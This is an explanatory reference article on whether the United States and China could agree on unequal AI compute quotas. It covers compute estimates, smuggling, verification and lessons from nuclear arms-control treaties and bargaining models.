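# Verification, secrecy and whether rival states would accept unequal AI compute quotas

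## What are compute quotas, and where do the United States and China stand?

An AI compute quota is a limit, agreed between states, on how much computing power each may hold or use for artificial intelligence. No such quota is in force. Discussion of quotas centres on the United States and China, which lead the field. Neither wants to slow down alone. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so any quotas they accepted would probably be unequal, and each government would want to know that the other was keeping to its quota. With no compute treaty to study, the evidence on whether they could agree comes from arms control theory, older treaties and technical work on checking what computers are doing.

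### Compute as the thing to limit

AI developers use computing power, or compute, to train models and then to run them for users. Training is a very long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it does its task well. Running the finished model is called inference. Both run mostly on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese competitor.

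A simple count of chips is misleading because their performance varies so much. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations from the end of 2025, puts Nvidia's H200 at more than six times the processing power of the H20, a weakened version that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Analysts therefore calculate a national total by multiplying the number of each kind of chip by its performance and adding up the results.

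Even the choice of performance measure matters. On paper, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. In practice, the gap seems wider. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, a close relative of the H200. Suppose a treaty allowed the United States four times China's compute and measured compute by chips' paper specifications. If the Americans filled their quota with H200s and the Chinese theirs with 910Cs, the real ratio would be about 5:1.

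Compute quotas limit chips rather than other AI inputs mostly because a state can count chips. They are physical objects that come from a small number of factories and need large buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and leave little trace. The United States also leads in chips. McGuire holds that this is its only advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and power generation. If he is right, a compute quota would lock in the one advantage the United States has, and Chinese negotiators would probably recognize this.

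The compute ratio is the leading state's quota divided by the trailing state's, so 4:1 means that the leading state (at present the United States) may have four times as much compute as the trailing state (at present China). The ratio doesn't determine the size of the quotas, since ten million chips against one million is 10:1, and so is one million against a hundred thousand. McGuire estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a 10:1 ratio equals a lag of about nineteen months and a 4:1 ratio a lag of about a year, provided that both sides put the same fraction of their chips into their largest run.

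A quota on the chips a state holds differs from a cap on the size of a single training run. Under a run cap, no developer may spend more than a set number of operations on training one model, but a state with ten times the chips can still do ten times as many runs at once, serve ten times as many users, or set ten times as many AI agents to work on research. A holdings quota restricts all of these uses together, but it lets the state put all its chips into one enormous run. It also slows training without limiting its size, because a state with few chips can reach any total of operations if it waits long enough. Inspectors must find and count hardware to check a holdings quota, while a run cap requires them to know what the hardware is doing.

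### The present ratio

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in April 2026, estimates the American advantage at roughly 10:1, with a likely range of 9:1 to 12:1. The ratio compares each country's total stock of AI chips, weighted by performance, so it is the closest available measure of what a quota would limit.

McGuire's numbers are much more lopsided because he instead compared the computing power of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei each produce in a year. He put Nvidia's output at 4.5 million chips in 2025 and assumed it would grow by half in each of the next two years. For Huawei he ran two cases. In the first, output rises from 400,000 chips in 2025 to two million by 2027. In the second, which is deliberately generous, it rises from 800,000 to four million over the same period.

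| Estimate | What it compares | American to Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | Stock of AI chips in each country | About 10:1 (range 9:1 to 12:1) |
| McGuire, generous case for Huawei | Yearly output, Nvidia against Huawei | 20:1 in 2025, 25:1 in 2026, 50:1 in 2027 |
| McGuire, median case for Huawei | Yearly output, Nvidia against Huawei | Above 33:1, rising to about 100:1 in 2027 |

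The two sets of figures are compatible because China's stock includes Nvidia chips that were smuggled in or that its companies bought before export controls tightened. Nvidia also sells to customers in many countries besides the United States, and Nvidia and Huawei are not the only makers. But if China had to rely on domestic production, the ratio of stocks would rise well above 10:1 as old chips wore out.

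Imports could reverse that. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and McGuire estimated that three million of them in 2026 would amount to 9% of all the computing power Nvidia made that year. With the 4% that Huawei would make in the generous case, China would acquire 13 units of new compute for every 91 that went elsewhere. That is a gap of 7:1, compared with 25:1 without the sales. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is accurate, H200s have probably not narrowed the gap much so far.

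All of these estimates depend on a figure for Chinese production, which outsiders cannot observe well. For Huawei's output in 2025, the commentator in AI Frontiers cited estimates of 200,000 chips from the Trump administration and about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Chinese companies have rented American chips in overseas data centres, so a treaty would also have to settle whether such compute counts against the state where the chips are located or the state whose companies use them.

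### A ratio in American export policy

The United States already uses a ratio in its rules for selling chips to China, though China has not agreed to it. In January 2026 the administration allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia's American customers. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wanted a stricter rule. According to AI Frontiers, his proposal would allow exports only while total American data-centre compute was at least ten times China's. The intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio each year, and sales would stop or resume based on that estimate.

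The commentator replied by proposing a target of 8:1 or 9:1, a little below the present ratio, to leave room for some exports. The commentator also raised the more practical objection that if an agency misjudged the ratio once, it would approve or block a year's worth of orders by mistake. Because chips last for years, the effects would continue after the agency corrected its error. Such a misjudgment could easily happen, since the April estimate ranges from 9:1 to 12:1. Moolenaar's threshold falls inside that range, so the same evidence could justify stopping all sales or allowing them.

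That sort of error is a bigger problem in a treaty than in an export rule. The United States can change its own export rule whenever it likes, but a treaty would require two governments to accept the same numbers, and one of them would be accepting the smaller share.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, but the talks have stayed well short of setting limits. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry later confirmed that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to share best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) welcomed the dialogue and argued for keeping it to a modest exchange between technical experts,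 without trading concessions. They were responding to McGuire and others, who hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

The modest version prevailed at a summit in Washington in September, where the two sides formally set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI Dialogue". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science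 adviser, said that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

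None of these agreements limits compute, and none provides for inspection.

Employees of the leading AI companies have pressed for something stronger. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement in which they asked Washington to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Willison (2026) soon afterwards gave the number as 1,324. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, and they believed that every company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down by itself. They did not call for a halt or mention quotas.

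By mid-September several industry leaders had said that AI development needs to slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed global competition and Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means judging from the collected evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. A government may judge wrongly, either by missing a violation or by seeing one where there is none. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes what one might want to verify about AI, such as that a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo builds verification tools, so its optimism about them is to be expected. For a quota on holdings, the basic claim to verify is simpler to state, which is that a country has no more than a set amount of compute.

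The evidence comes from monitoring, which a state can do with or without its rival's help. Unilateral monitoring relies on satellites, intelligence and public records, and part of it is known in arms-control treaties as "national technical means". The yearly estimate that Moolenaar wants from the intelligence agencies would come from unilateral monitoring. In cooperative monitoring, the rival agrees to declare what it has, admit inspectors or let the other side install devices at its sites.

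Intrusiveness is how much access a verification method needs and how much it can reveal beyond compliance. A satellite photograph of a data centre needs no access. An inspector who walks through the building to count chips will also learn its layout, cooling and perhaps security arrangements, and a device that records traffic between the chips could reveal much more. Amodo proposes that the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including the models and their training data.

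Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A state could do it openly, by renouncing the treaty and using every chip it can find. It could also prepare in secret by building hidden capacity, which is compute above its quota that the other side does not detect in time. Chips are fairly well suited to secret stockpiling because they stay useful for years. For example, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

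An unequal quota makes verification more pressing. The trailing state has accepted less and will want proof that the leading state's larger share really is capped. The leading state will want proof that its rival has no hidden chips that reduce the lead it negotiated. Satellites and spies can provide some of that proof, but the rest has to come from inspections inside the other country's data centres, which may also reveal where the chips are, how good they are and what they are used for. A rival could use that knowledge in a conflict or in the AI race, and the two states may not lose equally by revealing it. One of them might reject a ratio it would otherwise accept because of the inspections, or demand a larger quota in exchange for allowing them.

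## How does confidence that a rival is complying change the ratio a state will accept?

The ratio written in a treaty holds only if both states keep to their quotas. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to consider what the ratio would be if its rival cheated. The more compute the rival could hide, the more favorable the written ratio has to be for the government to accept it. A simple model shows how far this can shrink the range of ratios that both states would accept. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

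### How doubt narrows the range

Let L be the leading state's quota and F the trailing state's, so that the compute ratio is L/F. Let h be the hidden capacity that each state fears in the other. Suppose the leading state insists on having at least twice its rival's compute even if the rival cheats. A cheating rival would hold F + h, so L must be at least 2(F + h). Dividing by F gives the lowest ratio the leading state will accept:

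L/F ≥ 2(1 + h/F)

Suppose also that the trailing state will put up with a rival that has four times its compute, but no more. If the leading state cheated it would hold L + h, so L + h must not exceed 4F. That gives the highest ratio the trailing state will accept:

L/F ≤ 4 − h/F

Now set the trailing state's quota at 20 units (a unit might be 100,000 chips).

| Hidden capacity feared (h) | Lowest ratio the leading state accepts | Highest ratio the trailing state accepts |
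|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 13.3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 3.25 (no deal) |

Doubt about a rival's compliance makes each state want a ratio more favorable to itself, so the range of ratios both would accept shrinks from both ends. Above about 13.3 units, no ratio is acceptable to both, even though both would have signed at 3:1 if they had trusted each other.

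Suspicion raises the lower end of the range of ratios both states would accept more than it lowers the upper end. The leading state wants two chips for every one its rival has, so it wants two more for each chip the trailing state might be hiding. If the trailing state might be hiding 10 units and everyone trusted the leading state, the range would be 3 to 4. If instead the leading state might be hiding 10 units and everyone trusted the trailing state, it would be 2 to 3.5. The ratios between 2 and 3 are the best ones for the trailing state, and the leading state rejects them because it doubts the trailing state's compliance. The trailing state therefore has a lot to gain from proving that it complies, and might even offer closer inspection in return for a larger quota.

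This effect is stronger when the ratio is more lopsided. The present ratio is about 10:1. If the leading state insisted on at least 8:1 and the trailing state would accept up to 12:1, the range of ratios acceptable to both would close once hidden capacity reached four-ninths of the trailing state's quota, compared with two-thirds in the first example.

The model leaves out what inspections cost a state in lost secrecy, which formal bargaining theories of arms control put at the centre.

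### Small quotas and large ones

Both formulas depend on h/F, the hidden capacity as a share of the trailing state's quota. If that quota were 40 units instead of 20, the same 10 hidden units would leave a range of 2.5 to 3.75. A treaty that makes deep cuts to both states' compute therefore needs better verification than one with generous quotas.

Conservative critics of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, thought the same about warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* repeated the view that verification matters more at low warhead levels. It added that the checks in the earlier START I treaty were meant for a limit of 6,000 warheads, where they only had to give some confidence that any cheating would be insignificant.

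When quotas are unequal, the same amount of hidden compute changes the ratio more if the trailing state hides it. With quotas of 80 and 20, a ratio of 4:1, ten hidden units would add half to the trailing state's quota and lower the real ratio to about 2.7:1. The same ten units would add an eighth to the leading state's quota and raise the real ratio to 4.5:1.

Counting errors favor the leading state instead, because they grow with the number of chips to be counted. Inspectors who are accurate to within 5% might miss one unit in the trailing state and four in the leading state. Those four units equal a fifth of the trailing state's quota and raise the ratio from 4:1 to 4.2:1, which is more than the trailing state in the model will accept. Both states therefore have reason to demand strict checks, but the leading state will mostly want a thorough search for undeclared sites, while the trailing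 state will care more about a precise count at the declared ones.

Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips have been wrong by 5%. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns these chips, converting the different models into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. According to its *Changelog* (2026), in April it corrected a mistake in how it subtracted the chips of one American company, Oracle, from a leftover category of other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is almost as many as the 1.12 million chips attributed to China in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which used Epoch AI's data.

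Google's stock is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the chips that Google designs for itself at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The 1.4 million gap between those bounds is larger than the entire stock attributed to China. Inspectors with access to Google's records could produce a much more precise estimate, but a Chinese government relying on unilateral monitoring would face uncertainty of roughly this size.

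### How large might hidden capacity be?

The best public evidence on the Chinese side comes from smuggling. In *Diversion and resale*, Juniewicz (2026) made two estimates of how many chips had entered China in violation of American export controls. One used indictments and press investigations of chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains to smugglers. The other used reporting on the grey market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handled. The combined estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China had bought or made about 1.2 million legally. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling has come to light, which Juniewicz put at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

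Suppose a treaty set China's quota at 1.2 million and all the smuggled chips were in addition to it. Under the formula above, the leading state's minimum ratio would rise from 2:1 to about 2.5:1 on the low estimate of smuggling, 3.1:1 on the median and 4.7:1 on the high one. The trailing state would not accept 4.7:1 even if it trusted the leading state completely.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because China could declare the smuggled chips and count them against its quota, and inspectors would probably find some of the rest. But it gives an idea of how much compute a country may own beyond what outsiders have counted. Official statistics don't resolve the uncertainty, because they conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

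A single secret data centre would matter much less. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state concealed a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, its rivals could not be sure of finding it. Against a quota of 1.2 million, even the largest such site would raise the minimum ratio the leading state would accept only from 2:1 to about 2.2:1. Several sites of that size, or many smaller ones, would be needed to ruin a deal.

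### Finding cheating before it pays

So far the model has treated hidden chips as permanently hidden, but in practice a lot depends on how soon someone finds them.

In a hypothetical five-year agreement, the trailing state has a quota of 20 units and hides another 10. Its legal chips provide 100 unit-years of computing. The hidden chips add 50 if nobody finds them, but only 5 if inspectors find them and shut them down after six months. Early detection therefore cuts hidden computing from 50% of the legal amount to 5%. If the leading state's cheating would be discovered just as quickly, the range of acceptable ratios returns to almost its full width, 2.1 to 3.95.

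That calculation is misleading if six months of extra computing is enough to give a state a lasting advantage. The state might train one very capable model and keep it after losing the chips. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warned that a regime that detects a prohibited training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise want violations detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage in AI development.

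American arms-control officials call this standard "effective verification". Paul Nitze, a negotiator for the Reagan administration, explained it to senators in 1988, when they were considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He said that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to find out in time to respond and deny it the benefit. A treaty can meet this standard even if cheating too small to matter militarily would go unnoticed.

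The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* applied Nitze's definition to New START in 2010 and judged the treaty effectively verifiable. The treaty let American inspectors count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten checks of missiles chosen at random would have had a 65% chance of catching at least one, and thirty checks over three years would have had a 96% chance. If Russia had done this to only one missile in fifty, the chance over three years would have been 45%.

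The committee could accept that because Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told it in a letter that extra Russian warheads would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate. American submarines at sea would survive an attack, and the United States could respond by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still wanted the president to certify every year that monitoring would give "timely warning" if Russia prepared to break out.

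It also recognised that the stored warheads worried Russia and might lead it to build up its own reserves. A compute treaty could easily have the same problem. If the leading state kept spare chips in a warehouse to respond to cheating, it could tolerate more doubt about its rival, but the trailing state would see those chips as a means of breakout and add them to its own estimate of h. Stored chips also can't take away a model that the rival has already trained, whereas stored warheads can offset a rival's extra warheads.

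### Objections to the American standard

The Senate committee noted that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence. The best verification persuades a state not to cheat, and it can do so without being very likely to detect cheating. In the example of one missile in fifty, ten inspections would have an 18% chance of exposing the cheating within a year. That might well be enough to deter Russia, if exposure would harm it more than a few extra warheads would help.

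Conservatives complained that the standard was too easy to meet. In July 2010, a State Department report described the benefits Russia could expect from cheating as "questionable", according to The Washington Times (2010). The senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked in response why the United States had gone to the trouble and expense of negotiating a treaty it expected Moscow to violate. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) called the treaty's checks far less effective than those of the original START and named rapid breakout as a key flaw.

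Some of this disagreement was about facts, such as how many inspections the treaty allowed, but much of it was about Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* called for any judgment of effectiveness to include the parties' compliance history, and so did The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Two people who agree about what an inspection can detect may still disagree about what a country with a given history is likely to try.

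### Who decides how much doubt is tolerable?

In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher argues that how much verification a government considers sufficient depends on its political beliefs, for example about its rival's intentions or the usefulness of nuclear weapons. No instrument can measure these, so technical experts can't settle the question.

Her main evidence is how the American standard changed during the Cold War. In the 1960s a group of strategists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held that satellites and other unilateral means were "adequate" for limited agreements if they could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time. They also believed that the risk of war had little to do with the exact balance of forces. Reagan's officials thought that even low-level cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage, so they demanded on-site inspections.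 (Some of them, Gallagher adds, made the demand because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse.)

Nitze defined "effective" in almost the same way as the Cambridge group defined "adequate", yet Gallagher describes the Reagan standard as much more stringent. The difference must lie mostly in what each group counted as militarily significant, which supports her argument.

Daley applies Gallagher's work to AI and gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out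 underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of undeclared training run a compute treaty must be able to detect, and how quickly.

In *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange about verification, Christopher Ford said that conservatives tend to worry more about verification because they trust an adversary's good faith less. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification suggests that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

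Instruments still matter. Daley says that technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers, and the model shows why that is useful. On Juniewicz's figures, hidden capacity could be anywhere from a quarter of China's known stock to more than all of it. An American senator who disliked a treaty could cite the high end of that range, and a supporter could cite the low end from the same study. If inspections narrowed the range to between 2% and 5%, the opponent would have to argue openly that the ratio itself was unacceptable.

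Most of Gallagher's evidence concerns American politics and nuclear weapons, so it is a weaker guide to how the Chinese leadership would decide what to tolerate.

### Limits that move

The model gives each state a single fixed limit, 2:1 for one and 4:1 for the other, but real governments contain people who want different things from an agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes between those who want disarmament, those who want a stable balance and those who want an advantage over the rival. An official who wants an advantage may reject a ratio that a colleague who wants stability would accept. Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once. If so, a state's limit is whatever ratio a large enough coalition will support, and an election can change it even if the evidence about cheating stays the same.

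The ratios each side will accept also depend on what it expects to happen without a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a trade-off between the gains both sides get from cooperating and each side's wish for the best possible terms. Weisiger writes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear conflict clear. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect and lead both governments to accept ratios they had refused.

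A state that expected to win the race outright would do the opposite. If the leading state insisted on 5:1 and the trailing state would accept no more than 4:1, they could not reach a deal even with perfect verification.

Better information can also end a deal if it shows a government that it has underestimated its rival. This never happens in the model, because each state already plans for the worst and new information can only reassure it. Part of the nuclear record fits that assumption. When American inspectors began visiting Soviet and Russian bases, they found that some earlier estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high.

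Estimates of China's compute leave plenty of room for that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked backwards from the amount of AI that people and companies in China use. Its central figure was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the answer ranged from 1.9 to 5.6 million depending on what share of the chips is running at any given moment. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest American cloud companies own over 70% of a world total of about 20 million, or roughly 14 million. Compared with the lowest Chinese figure, that is a lead of more than 7:1. Compared with the highest, it is 2.5:1. (All of these ratios are below 10:1, probably in part because ChinaTalk's method also picks up chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

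The two governments could agree to freeze their stocks at the present level and then let inspectors count them. If the White House had promised Congress a 7:1 lead and the inspectors reported 2.5:1, Congress would probably want to abandon the agreement, even though China had broken no rule. A Chinese government that foresaw this might hide chips that the agreement would let it keep.

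## Why can inspections that reassure one side endanger the other?

Inspections can endanger the inspected state because information that proves compliance can also help a rival in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Their paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, uses this trade-off to explain why states seldom let a rival's inspectors go wherever they like, even when doing so could remove the fear of cheating and end an expensive arms race.

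Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states spend so much on arms when they could agree to spend less. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals could in principle work out what their arms race would lead to, agree on that result and keep the money. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why they don't, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can open its territory to inspectors. A theory of arms control therefore has to explain why states stay closed.

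### A state that might arm and a state that watches

In their model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. One might arm, and the other monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division or takes costly action against its rival, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. After an offer, the arming state decides whether to allow inspections and whether to accept. If it accepts, it then decides whether to invest in new arms.

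If an investment succeeds, both states know at once, and the newly armed state can demand better terms from then on. If it fails, the investing state can try again in the next period, but the monitoring state may have noticed the attempt. Satellites and spies give the monitoring state some chance of noticing, inspectors give it a better one, and there are no false alarms.

Without a deal, the arming state invests, and its rival either tolerates this or responds with war or counter-arming. According to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the arming state also keeps inspectors out because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and its rival would then offer it worse terms. It isn't trying to conceal the arming, which both states already know about.

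Under a deal, the arming state refrains from investing and the monitoring state rewards it with a more generous division. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the reward stops and both states act as they would without a deal.

### How much detection a deal needs

A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
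|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit in the next period is worth today, as a fraction | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.2, then 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an investment that has failed so far | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from a deal compared with having none | 1 |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.1 |
| W | What the future is worth to the arming state once it has the new arms | W − V = 4 |
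| V | What the future is worth to it without a deal, which is what it gets if caught | (see W) |

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new arms minus their cost. The left side is the expected punishment. The monitoring state can offer at most the whole surplus S as a reward, since it would prefer no deal to giving up more. The cheater loses that reward if its investment succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the investment fails but the monitoring state detects it.

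The values in the table are invented. With λ at 0.2, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62. The punishment is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so τ must be at least 0.61. If arming is half as likely to succeed in any one period and nothing else changes, the temptation drops to 0.26 and a detection rate of 0.21 is enough. (In the full model S, W and V partly depend on λ, so this isolates one effect and does not solve the whole game.)

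A state that can arm quickly needs much closer watching than one that arms slowly. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspections. Like the critics of New START, Coe and Vaynman expect low limits to need closer monitoring than high ones.

### How much openness a state can bear

When satellites and spies can't reach the required detection rate, the arming state has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the state it inspects. They rule out the reverse, reasoning that a state would already have published any information that would make it stronger if known.

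Openness creates a second way for the deal to fail. The monitoring state might decide that what its inspectors have learned is too useful to waste, and attack or start an arms race while it has the advantage. To prevent this, the deal must also satisfy

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the value to the monitoring state of starting a conflict while its rival is open to inspection. The right side is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future, which is 10 in the example. The left side adds up what each state could get by leaving the deal, the monitoring state by exploiting what it has learned and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and beginning to arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states share before either can leave. If the left side is larger, no division will keep both states in the deal.

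With λ at 0.2, the condition holds as long as M is no more than about 0.31 above what the monitoring state expects without a deal, so inspectors can reveal secrets worth a little under a third of the surplus. With λ at 0.1, the margin grows to 0.71. Fast arming therefore makes a deal harder because it requires more detection and leaves less room for leaks.

Openness has a maximum, because M rises as inspectors see more, and a minimum set by the detection condition. Inspections shift the minimum somewhat, because the monitoring state could now punish cheating by attacking a rival whose secrets it knows. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Suppose the monitoring state needs a detection rate of 0.61 and would be tempted to exploit what it learned if the rate exceeded 0.7. Any inspection regime with a detection rate between those figures would work. If the temptation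 began at 0.5, no regime would work, although both states would gain from a deal and neither planned to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could raise the detection rate as far as necessary without weakening itself. Even if it could arm fast and its rival could respond only slowly, the rival would be no worse off for signing, because it would face the same fast arming without a deal. Both would also save the cost of the race.

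That argument depends on the monitoring state being able to respond as well under the deal as it could before. A state that had scrapped weapons or closed factories to comply would have to rebuild them first, so it would be right to worry about a fast-arming rival even if it could see everything.

In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and monitor the other. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no deal, even if the other has nothing to fear from inspectors. The extension covers deals in which both states admit inspectors and deals in which neither does, but not deals in which both accept limits and only the less vulnerable one admits inspectors.

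### What makes the trade-off severe

Inspections have to be most intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or easy to mistake for something civilian. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and requires large plants, of which there are few. Building the weapon is a small job that could be done at any of many military bases, and its explosives tests look like ordinary ones. Inspectors checking the ban on weapon-building would therefore have to see far more of the country's military.

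A closed political system also has more to lose from a given inspection than an open one, because it has kept more hidden. Inspectors will learn little that is both new and dangerous if private companies own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on most of what happens there. But where the army owns the sites and also keeps the government in power, inspectors may learn about corruption, dissent among officers or the weakness of other forces.

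*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) divides the technological part of this problem into two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical features, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more monitoring to detect a violation. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement, because other weapons use the same technology or are located in the same place.

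Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. Some of them changed type over time, so there are 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
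| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, the nuclear one with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". The only agreement there is the ban on biological weapons, which has major verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States still accept inspectors in their nuclear plants, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the plants being isolated from the rest of the military and the economy.

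Satellites are the most persuasive case because their military and peaceful uses became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s the United States could tell Soviet scientific satellites from military ones, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Worsening relations may have contributed, but they did not stop the superpowers from signing a missile agreement in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalled. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

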